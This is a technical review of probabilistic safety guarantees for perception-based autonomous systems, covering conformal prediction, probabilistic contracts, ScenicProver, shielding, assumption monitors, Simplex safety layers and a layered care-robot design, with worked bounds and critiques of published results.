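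Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write such a loop as three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)  yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ  uₖ = h(yₖ)

Here xₖ is the true state at step k, yₖ the network's estimate of the relevant part of that state, vₖ the error in that estimate and uₖ the controller's command. The single term vₖ represents the combined effect of the camera, the scene and the network. Engineers know f, which describes how the vehicle moves, and h, the controller. They start from every permitted initial state, allow every error up to a limit b, and calculate a set containing every state the vehicle could be in one step later. They repeat this up to step T, a procedure called reachability analysis. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all errors up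 to b.

A run can leave these sets only if some error exceeded b, so

P(safe for T steps) ≥ P(|vₖ| ≤ b at every step) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the failure probability that the perception certificate permits. In terms of the chain rule, the controller works with probability 1 given that perception has worked, so combining the two results costs nothing. The condition "at every step" is demanding, however. A network that stays within the limit on 99.9% of images could still exceed it once in every run of 1,000 images.

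### Contracts with probabilities

Ordinary contract theory cannot describe a component that meets its guarantee only most of the time. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) extends the theory to systems that involve chance, with contracts for reliability and for availability. Reliability is the probability that a run satisfies the contract, and availability is the fraction of time that the system satisfies it. The car needs a reliability contract, because a single collision is a failure even if the rest of the drive goes well.

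They also showed that established verification methods can check whether a system satisfies such a contract and whether one contract refines another. A contract refines another if any component that meets the first also meets the second, so an engineer can safely replace the second with the first. In the report that preceded this work, *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), a contract specifies whether each of certain inputs is probabilistic or may take any permitted value. The car's loop needs both treatments because the controller's proof allows any error up to the limit, while the perception certificate assigns a probability to errors beyond it.

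Later theories cover more kinds of system. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* lets a component carry several contracts for different requirements, and its refinement relation still holds when the component becomes part of a larger system. Hampus and Nyberg developed a theory for general systems with inputs and outputs, and they list machine learning, human behaviour and sensors that report ghost objects among the reasons for needing probabilities. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) write in *ScenicProver* that recent work of this kind is mainly abstract theory and leaves out how to establish that a real component meets its contract.

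### How ScenicProver combines tests and proofs

ScenicProver is a tool that builds a safety argument for a whole system from evidence about its components. It is based on Scenic, a language in which a short program describes a probability distribution over scenes, such as traffic with varying weather and vehicles. A simulator then runs each scene.

Users write contracts in a temporal logic, which has words such as "always" and "next" to describe a sequence of time steps. One contract in the braking example requires the controller to command full braking at every step where the next distance reading is at or below a danger threshold plus the permitted error. A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so a contract may have a high probability of being satisfied only because its assumption seldom holds.

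The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

- Tests: ScenicProver simulates a fixed number of random scenes and calculates a lower bound on the probability of success from the number of passes, at a chosen confidence level.
- Proofs: the user supplies a mathematical proof and a program called Lean checks it. The probability is then 1.
- Assumptions: the user enters a probability and a confidence level from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's specification.

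If two components meet their contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver gives a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 that the combination meets its contract, which is the sum bound for a chain. If the evidence for the two components is independent, their confidence levels multiply. Without independence, the union bound still gives 99.8% for two certificates at 99.9% confidence, almost the same as the product.

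Another rule, the weak merge, combines two contracts that cover the same component under different conditions. If the first has probability p₁ in a share w of scenes and the second has p₂ in the rest, the merged contract has probability wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. When the user has proved the first contract, the tool can count every scene that meets its assumption as a pass without simulating it. To do this, the tool must be able to check the assumption from the scene's starting conditions, such as the weather.

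### The braking example

In the main case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind another. It uses the median of the distance readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within 10 centimetres of the truth, the median is too, whatever the third reading is. Perception is therefore provably accurate in clear weather behind a wide car, which covers 35% of the scenes. The proof requires both guaranteed sensors to work, so it does not show how often sensors fail together.

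Vin and colleagues proved that the controller brakes when it should. They assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that the brakes slow the car as specified with at least 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence. They then spent eight hours on simulation with each of two methods. One tested perception in all conditions, and the other used the proof where it applied and tested only the remaining conditions.

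| | Tests in all conditions | Proof plus tests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid scenes simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes passed by proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Perception failures | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole loop | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The 1% allowance for the brakes lowers the bounds for the whole loop by one percentage point, and these bounds hold at 99.8% confidence. With the proof, 15 minutes of simulation gave a better bound than eight hours without it. Vin and colleagues explain that the proof lets them devote all their testing to the uncertain conditions.

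The published counts suggest that this accounts for only a small part of the difference. If perception never fails in the scenes that the proof covers, all failures must be in the other scenes. Those make up about two-thirds of the total, and the second method found failures in 5.4% of them. The first method should therefore have found about 130 failures, but it found 220, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the two runs differed in some other way, or the simulated sensors sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof relies on, in which case the bound of 94.59% isn't valid for this simulation. With 130 failures, the first method would have reached about 94.4%, and the second's advantage would have shrunk from 3 percentage points to about 0.2.

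The first method also differed from a usual test of the whole system because it counted a failure whenever the distance reading was off by more than 10 centimetres, even if the car stayed well clear. A test that counted a failure only when the car came too close might have given a higher bound than either method.

A second case study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, gives a cleaner comparison. The drone must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and must move closer to either surface when it is far away. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based estimate, and the proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind, which are 53% of the total. In eight hours, testing the whole drone produced 1,752 flights without a failure. In the same time, the combined method simulated 1,738 flights in the other conditions, also without a failure, and the proof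 covered another 1,980 scenes. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on the probability of success was 99.61% for whole-drone testing and 99.81% for the combined method. The combined method's upper bound on the failure rate is about half as high because it covered about twice as many scenes. In general, if a proof covers a share s of the scenes and no simulated run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is multiplied by about 1 − s.

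This gain depends on assuming that the sensor and flight-response specifications always hold within their stated conditions. If they led to failures in only 0.4% of the scenes they cover, the gain would disappear. All the bounds also apply to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

A comparison of simulation time leaves out the effort of writing proofs. The researchers spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand. Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver derives the statement to prove from the contract and Lean checks each proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot make the tool accept a false theorem.

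### Turning past errors into a bound

ScenicProver starts from a fixed error limit and measures how often perception stays within it. With conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses a probability and gets the corresponding error limit.

Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 runs. If the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the runs. It therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. More generally, for N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the recorded error whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The errors may follow any distribution, as long as the runs are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable.

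For a claim of 99.9%, this formula needs at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999, the limit is the largest recorded error. This is an average certificate because the probability is averaged over the recorded runs as well as the new one. For a 95% claim based on 99 runs, a particular set of runs may be unusually favourable, and about 1 time in 40 the resulting limit covers less than 90% of future runs.

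Taking the largest error in each run accounts for the dependence between successive images. A simpler method is to calculate a separate limit for each step and add up the failure probabilities. With 100 steps and a total failure probability of 5%, each step is allowed only 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 runs and gives very wide limits.

But a single error limit for the whole run must cover the largest error at any point in it. Suppose a small racing car estimates its position to within 5 centimetres on the straights and 40 centimetres in the corners, where walls reflect the laser pulses at awkward angles. If the proof must allow for 40 centimetres throughout, the set of possible positions grows at every step and soon reaches the walls, even if the car would have stayed clear of them.

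Geng and colleagues therefore let the limit vary with the state. They divide the possible states into regions and record each run's largest error in every region it visits. Each region gets its own limit and a share of the permitted failure probability. If the shares add up to α, then by the union bound every error stays within its region's limit throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. A search program sets the boundaries and shares, giving priority to regions that the system visits often and to the early part of a run, since early uncertainty has longer to grow. Using more regions lets the limits fit the errors more closely, but leaves each region with a smaller share of α and less data.

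The reachability analysis becomes harder because a set of possible states may span several regions and split into branches, which the software has to follow separately. Geng and colleagues merge branches that largely overlap. They tested the method on a simulated car that must climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The reachable sets were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose limits varied with time.

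### How time weakens the guarantee

A conformal limit of this kind covers runs of a fixed length. Another approach certifies each decision separately, and its guarantee weakens with every step. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) gives a bound that shows this.

They consider a system with a finite number of states and a network that assigns one of a finite number of labels to what the camera records. From labelled data, they estimate how often each true state produces each label, and put a confidence interval around each estimate. As the system runs, a program called a shield uses the intervals to calculate which probabilities for the current state are consistent with the labels and actions so far. It permits an action only if, under all of these probabilities, the action is acceptable with probability at least β. An acceptable action keeps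 the system in a safe set of states for one more step with probability at least γ. Over H steps,

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

The per-step probabilities may be multiplied because the guarantee for each step holds whatever the system has observed before.

This bound is valid only if all the intervals contain the true frequencies, which happens with probability at least λ over the training data. In the terms used for other certificates, λ is the confidence level. A model with 16 states and 16 labels has 256 intervals, so for λ = 95% the union bound allows each one an error probability of only about 1 in 5,000.

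If each step is safe with probability 0.999, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. To keep the bound at 0.99 over the same number of steps, each step would have to be safe with probability about 0.99999.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the bound with simulated runs on two small tasks. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and in Obstacle, an agent must cross a grid without hitting anything. In these models γ is 1, so the certified value is βᴴ. For the simulations, they chose the network's error frequencies from within the intervals, either at random or by searching for values that caused many failures.

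| Task | Steps | β | Certified | Observed, random frequencies | Observed, harmful frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| TaxiNet | 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Obstacle | 25 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Obstacle | 25 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The observed figures, each the share of 200 runs that did not fail, are far above the certified values. The proof assumes that at every step the action only just passes the threshold and the network's error frequencies take their worst permitted values, and this pessimism compounds over the run. But the runs that did not fail include those in which the shield blocked every available action and the system got stuck. In Obstacle, with β at 0.95, about 80% of runs ended this way, and only about 13% finished safely.

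The method also becomes slow as models grow. The researchers could run the shield with the full guarantee on models of 16 and 50 states, but not on those of 82 and 344. A version that needs less computation ran on all four but has no proof of soundness.

### When the loop changes what perception receives

The controller's actions determine where the car goes and therefore which images the network receives next. Suppose a network makes a serious error on 1% of images near the centre of a lane and 10% near its edge. If the controller keeps the car near the centre 95% of the time, the average error rate is 1.45%. If a different controller lets the car spend 30% of the time near the edge, the same network's average error rate is 3.7%. Errors can also cause more errors by pushing the car towards the edge.

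Changing the controller can invalidate a conformal limit, because the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues avoid this by recording all their runs with the controller they intend to verify. A maker that later adjusts the controller needs new runs for perception as well as a new proof.

The same is true of test evidence in ScenicProver. Vin and colleagues say that one advantage of components is that only the changed ones need new tests. This works when the maker retrains the network, because the controller's proof doesn't depend on the network. It may fail when the maker changes the controller, because a new controller changes the distribution of runs that the perception test results apply to.

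Scarbro and Mangal's intervals are less sensitive to this problem because they describe the network's errors separately for each true state. A new controller changes how often the system visits a state, but not how often the network mislabels that state. Fog or a dirty lens could change these error rates, and then the intervals may no longer contain the true rates. Dividing a continuous world into a few states also hides differences within each state, and the guarantee does not cover errors from that simplification.

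### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can try to detect when an assumption fails in use. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes how to combine several such detectors. Engineers first prove the system safe under a set of assumptions, for example that it starts in a suitable state and that its sensor noise stays within limits. They then build a monitor for each assumption to continually estimate the probability that it holds. The paper calls this estimate "confidence", but it is a probability that changes during a run, not a confidence level.

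If safety requires two assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply the monitors' outputs, so readings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of this product under several conditions:

- Each monitor is calibrated to within a known error. When a perfectly calibrated monitor reads 0.8, its assumption holds 80% of the time.
- Given the combined reading, the two assumptions hold or fail independently.
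- Once a monitor's own reading is known, the combined reading contains no further information about its assumption.

If the monitors' largest calibration errors are e₁ and e₂ and the combined reading x exceeds both, the two assumptions both hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). Because the system is proved safe whenever both hold, this is also a lower bound on the probability of safety. As in other chains of good components, the independence condition has little effect when the errors are small and the reading is high. With a reading of 0.95 and errors of 0.02, the formula gives 0.865, while the sum bound, which does not assume independence, gives 0.86. The condition matters much more when safety requires only one of two assumptions to hold, for example when one working sensor out of two is enough.

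The monitor predicts well in both directions only if a violated assumption also usually leads to a failure. Otherwise, it will raise many alarms on runs that end safely.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. In a third of the underwater runs, a fin could get stuck. The car's combined monitor gave a safe moment a higher reading than an unsafe one about 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 82% for the combined monitor and 80% and 66% for the separate ones.

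However, the car's two monitors had large calibration errors, as much as 0.16 and 0.32 in parts of their range, so even a combined reading of 0.95 guarantees a probability of only about 0.5. Such a reading may still help decide when to slow down or switch to a backup controller, but it can't restore the guarantee that the controller's proof gave while its assumptions held.

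## One certified safety layer beside an uncertified system

A learned controller doesn't need a certificate if a simpler, verified controller can always take over in time and keep the system safe. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

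### When the simple controller takes over

A complex controller normally runs the machine and may contain any number of faults. A safety controller can do much less, perhaps only stop the machine, but engineers have verified it. A decision module, also verified, chooses between the two at every step.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the condition for switching. A state is admissible if it violates no safety limit. It is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Because machines have inertia, some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a car heading for a wall 5 metres away at 100 km/h is in an admissible state, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore accepts a command from the complex controller only if the machine will still be in a recoverable state at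 the next check. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

The safety proof assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the decision module accepts the command, the next state is recoverable because the module has checked it. If the module rejects the command, the safety controller takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state, so the next state is also recoverable. The same argument applies at every later step. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if that controller is always wrong.

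A common way to implement the check is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin and switch as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 7.5) = 26.7 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the car may be 2 metres closer to an obstacle and moving slightly faster by the next check. The module therefore has to switch when the gap to the obstacle falls to 29.5 metres.

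The two controllers form a redundancy, and separate certificates guarantee no more for the pair than for the better component. Simplex works within that limit by making one component simple enough to certify very strongly, so nobody has to estimate how often the two fail together.

The recoverable set is hard to find. If engineers make it too large, the machine is unsafe, and if they make it too small, the safety controller keeps interrupting. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), switching conditions calculated in advance take little computation to check but can be conservative. Other designs verify commands while the system runs and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar choice in aviation. In Auto GCAS,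 which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre. One approach is to verify the manoeuvre, the monitor and the switch thoroughly beforehand. Another is to assume nothing about the backup controller and calculate its path during flight, so that the aircraft can always revert to the last path found safe. The second approach depends instead on accurately predicting the aircraft's motion.

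In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits for a minimum time before returning control to the complex controller, so that the safety controller can stabilise the vehicle first. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against a crash of a computer that both controllers share.

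### Perception Simplex

A verified braking controller can't stop for an undetected obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives a car's safety layer its own obstacle detector, an existing lidar program that uses geometry instead of learning. The program compares neighbouring laser returns from the bottom up. On flat ground, the line between two returns is nearly level. Where its angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks an obstacle. It doesn't try to identify the obstacle, since the car can stop without knowing what it is.

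Because the rule is explicit, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which introduced the method, could calculate which obstacles the program must detect. At distance x, the program finds every obstacle of height kx + b or more, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings, provided that the laser beams return from the obstacle, at least one beam hits the ground in front of it, and the obstacle is wide enough. For the lidar examined, the minimum width at 75 metres is 17 centimetres. The paper notes that these height limits apply only to the chosen program, so a different detector would need its own analysis.

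The detection distance determines a maximum safe speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the longest computing delay, then

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a car's rear, the speed limit in the researchers' simulation was 17.71 metres a second, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the program is certain to find so low an obstacle only at close range. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. Haze would therefore lower the speed limit to about 44 km/h. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre, so no beam would reach the ground and return, and there would be no guarantee at any speed.

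Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were outside the blind zone close to the car. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that the detector had missed nothing. Zero misses in 7,565 independent trials would show a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 at 95% confidence, but the evidence here is weaker because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames.

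In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle. When the car was below the speed limit and its learned software missed the vehicle, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Some cars still crashed because they started too close to stop.

The guarantee covers less than the general Simplex proof might suggest. The safety layer brakes only for obstacles that the learned layer has missed. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the learned layer detects it, the safety layer does not intervene, even if the car then hits the deer, because it cannot determine whether swerving would cause a worse crash. The car therefore relies on the learned layer to respond properly to whatever it detects. The theorem also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a pedestrian crossing the road, as in the Tempe crash. The analysis covers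 how the program separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter noise and group the points.

### Letting the safety layer use a learned output

Perception Simplex may brake hard for an obstacle in the next lane because its safety layer has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the learned layer's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere. Certification standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs, so the researchers had to determine when it could rely on them without losing the guarantee.

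They model how faults spread through the software. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault by itself makes the driving decision unsafe, and f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes. Let f₃ be the probability that a lane-detection fault spreads to the safety layer. The table gives the probability of an unsafe decision for each combination of faults, and its value when f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5.

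| Faulty function | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | f₁ = 0.1 | f₁ = 0.1 | f₁ = 0.1 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.55 | f₁ = 0.1 | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.325 |

The new design keeps the zero in the first row, the only case that Perception Simplex guarantees. The researchers conclude that it preserves the guarantee but carries a "marginally higher" risk when both functions fail. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic anyway, so correct lane detection is as basic an assumption as working brakes.

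They are right about the guarantee as stated, but the extra risk need not be marginal. Let b be the probability that lane detection is faulty and j the probability that both functions are faulty at once. Averaging over the rows of the table gives an overall failure probability of f₁b for Perception Simplex and f₁b + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)j for Synergistic Simplex. If each function is faulty 1 time in 1,000, Perception Simplex fails 10 times in 100,000. Synergistic Simplex fails almost equally often if the faults are independent, but if they always coincide it fails 32.5 times in 100,000, more than three times as often as Perception Simplex.

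Testing lane detection and obstacle detection separately cannot determine j. The paper calls the two functions independent because neither uses the other's output, but in the test car a single driving model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare could therefore hide a lane marking and an obstacle at the same time. The paper forbids the safety layer to use anything the learned obstacle detector depends on, such as an early image-processing step, because one fault could then disable both detectors. However, its definition of independence still allows lane and obstacle detection to share such a step.

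An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a safeguard that depended on the system it was guarding. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer controlling the fuel pumps kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Synergistic Simplex uses lane detection for the same reason.

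### The experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the 2026 design in a driving simulator without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned layer's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
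|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops. But ten runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The researchers also assumed that lane detection was always correct, and they never tested the case where both functions are faulty, in which the new design is less safe than the old one.

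In the new design, a second link sends the learned layer the constraint that its plan violates. The learned layer may then generate another plan, which the car follows only if the safety layer verifies it. Otherwise, the car brakes. This link cannot weaken the guarantee as long as the verification is sound and a safe action remains available. The driving model in the first simulator couldn't accept such constraints, so the researchers tested the link in another simulator with a different planner. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined the two links.

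### Replacing "never fails" with a probability

The zero in the table depends on several assumptions:

- The safety layer never fails within its verified conditions. The car must be below the speed limit, the air clear enough and the obstacle tall and wide enough.
- The lidar, the computers and the connections between them work.
- The brakes work and the road has enough grip.
- Lane detection is correct. Only the new design's safety layer needs this.
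- The takeover comes early enough. The speed limit of 17.71 metres a second assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the slowest detection and response times measured in the 2022 paper add up to 0.048 seconds. This lowers the limit by only 0.3 metres a second. Waiting for the next scan matters more. The 2026 experiments used two lidar scans a second, and adding half a second to the delay would lower the earlier limit to about 14.4 metres a second, or 52 km/h.

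All of these requirements must hold, so their failure probabilities add up. Suppose, for illustration, that in 100,000 approaches to a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, the safety layer fails within its verified conditions on 1, the lidar or a computer fails on 1, and the brakes fail on 0.1. On another 10, conditions are outside the verified range or the takeover is too late. With Perception Simplex, the car hits an obstacle that its learned layer missed on at most 12.1 of the 100,000 approaches. If lane detection puts the obstacle in the wrong lane on another 100, the bound for Synergistic Simplex is 112.1. The lower bound on the probability of avoiding such a collision falls from 99.988% to 99.888%. A flawless safety layer would reduce the Synergistic Simplex bound only to 111.1.

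If the learned layer misses 100 obstacles in 100,000, the car can hit at most 100 of the missed obstacles, whatever the safety layer does. Perception Simplex improves on that figure, but the bound for Synergistic Simplex is higher, at 112.1. Synergistic Simplex may still be much safer than the learned layer alone, but showing this requires data on how often lane errors coincide with missed obstacles.

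Littlewood and Rushby extend their product bound for a possibly perfect channel, which doesn't require independent failures, to a complex system with a simple monitor:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

Here F is the complex system's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor has any design fault that could make it miss a failure, and M is the failure rate from mechanisms the two share. If the learned layer misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the safety layer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a fault, design faults contribute at most 0.1 collisions per 100,000 approaches. The other 11.1 come from shared mechanisms and are counted in M. A neural network that detects lanes will almost certainly be wrong on some image, so no one can plausibly claim that a safety layer relying on it is perfect.

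### Hazards with no simple test or safe fallback

Simplex works when a simple component can recognise the danger and has an action that reliably averts it. Both conditions hold for a stationary obstacle in a car's path and for the ground ahead of an aircraft that can still pull up.

A monitor that works correctly can still fail to protect a system if it checks for the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a failed data connection, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did what its designers had specified. They doubt that a much better test was possible with the data available, and conclude that the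 aircraft probably needed a different design instead of a monitor.

The reset also made the emergency worse, so the fallback was not safe there. Hard braking can also be unsafe on a busy motorway, and the bounds above leave out any crashes it causes. Littlewood and Rushby consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a design fault good enough for a monitor that might miss a failure. Where a false alarm is dangerous, they suggest that the chance of a fault that could cause one may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

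Some hazards have no simple test. Lidar can measure the distance to an object, but no comparable measurement shows whether a driver's instruction is a mistake or whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. A safety layer could treat every pedestrian near the road as an obstacle, but the car would hardly move in a city.

Adding a safety layer for each hazard creates further dependencies. One layer might stop a car for an obstacle while another tries to move it off a railway crossing. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses assume-guarantee contracts for systems with several controllers, and derives each component's switching condition from that component's assumptions about its surroundings. In the car, the contract for the crossing layer would have to cover the case where the obstacle layer has already braked.

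## A care robot with three certified layers

A braking monitor can stop a robot before it hits someone, but it can't determine whether the robot should have entered the room. In their position paper of May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues assign that question to a separate layer. A language model plans the robot's work, and three layers check it. The first compares the plan with what the user wants and is allowed to ask for, the second compares the surroundings with the approved operational design domain, and the third limits how the robot moves. Nobody has built this robot. Bensalem and colleagues argue for the design and work through an example with illustrative probabilities.

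### One round and three contracts

A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check whether each resident is well and drinking enough, bring water if needed, and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods. The robot has a mobile base, an arm that yields when pushed, a depth camera and lidar. It works on two floors with moderate foot traffic.

The language model turns the instruction into a sequence of visits, assessments and deliveries. The User Layer checks this plan before the robot moves, and can approve it, ask for clarification or refuse. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours without the caregiver's permission, or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.

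The Operational Layer then uses the robot's sensors to check conditions in the building. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still within the domain, provided the robot stays below a speed limit. The domain covers rules as well as physical conditions, since a corridor that the robot can drive down may be closed to it at certain hours.

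The Functional Layer acts continuously while the robot moves. When a resident steps into the corridor on the way to Room 12, it makes the robot wait. While the arm hands over the water, it limits the force with a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that changes a command only as much as needed to keep the robot within safe limits. In Room 18, rearranged furniture blocks the delivery point. The Functional Layer cannot solve this, so it sends an updated obstacle map back to the Operational Layer, which can revise the constraints or request a new plan.

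| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person gave the instruction | The plan visits only authorised rooms, brings water under the right conditions and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | The User Layer's guarantee holds | The robot stays within its domain and below the speed limit, and skips any part of the plan that the domain rules out |
| Functional | The robot is within its domain and below the speed limit | There is no collision or excessive force, and any violation leads to a correction or a safe stop |

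Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, but no layer comes before the User Layer to supply its assumption. The User Layer is supposed to check permissions, yet its contract guarantees nothing if someone else is using a caregiver's login. If that happens on 1% of rounds, the lower bound for the whole robot drops by 1 percentage point, as wet floors lowered the bound for the warehouse cart.

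The layers also set forbidden zones and numerical limits, such as a top speed. The robot stays out of every forbidden zone and obeys the lowest limit, so no layer can relax a restriction that another has imposed.

Bensalem and colleagues make the Operational Layer deterministic, so that the same estimate of the surroundings always leads to the same decision. This helps an auditor reconstruct what happened, but the layer's guarantee still needs a probability because the estimate may be wrong. If the sensors fail to register that Room 15 is closed, for example, the layer will approve the visit every time.

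### The four expressions

Let U, O and F be the events that the User, Operational and Functional Layers' guarantees hold during a round, with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F. Let S be the sum of the three pairwise co-failure probabilities, one for each pair of layers. The paper gives four expressions for the probability that the robot is safe:

B1: P(safe) ≥ max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2)

B2: P(safe) ≥ max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + S)

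B3: P(safe) = 1 − P(at least one layer fails)

B4: P(safe) = p_U × P(O | U) × P(F | O and U)

B1 is the sum bound for a chain and B4 is the chain rule. B3 is true by definition, but calculating it from co-failure rates also requires the probability that all three layers fail together.

For the illustration, the paper sets p_U at 0.95, p_O at 0.90 and p_F at 0.92. The evidence for these figures is rather indirect. The first draws on tests of AgentSpec, a tool that enforces rules on agents. It stopped every hazardous action by agents with a physical body and more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents. For the second, the paper cites a finding that leading language models missed 12% of queries outside their assigned domain, and 71% when the queries were adversarially altered, and assumes that a purpose-built checker would fail on 10% of rounds. But results on written queries are weak evidence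 of how well a checker will judge a dark corridor. The third draws on experiments in which similar motion controls substantially reduced safety violations, but the paper doesn't derive 0.92 from a measured rate.

| Expression | Further information assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | None | 0.770 |
| B2 | Each pair of layers fails together on 2% of rounds | 0.830 |
| B3 | The same, and all three fail together on 0.4% | 0.826 |
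| B4 | P(O \| U) = 0.94 and P(F \| O and U) = 0.96 | 0.857 |
| Simple product | Independence | 0.787 |

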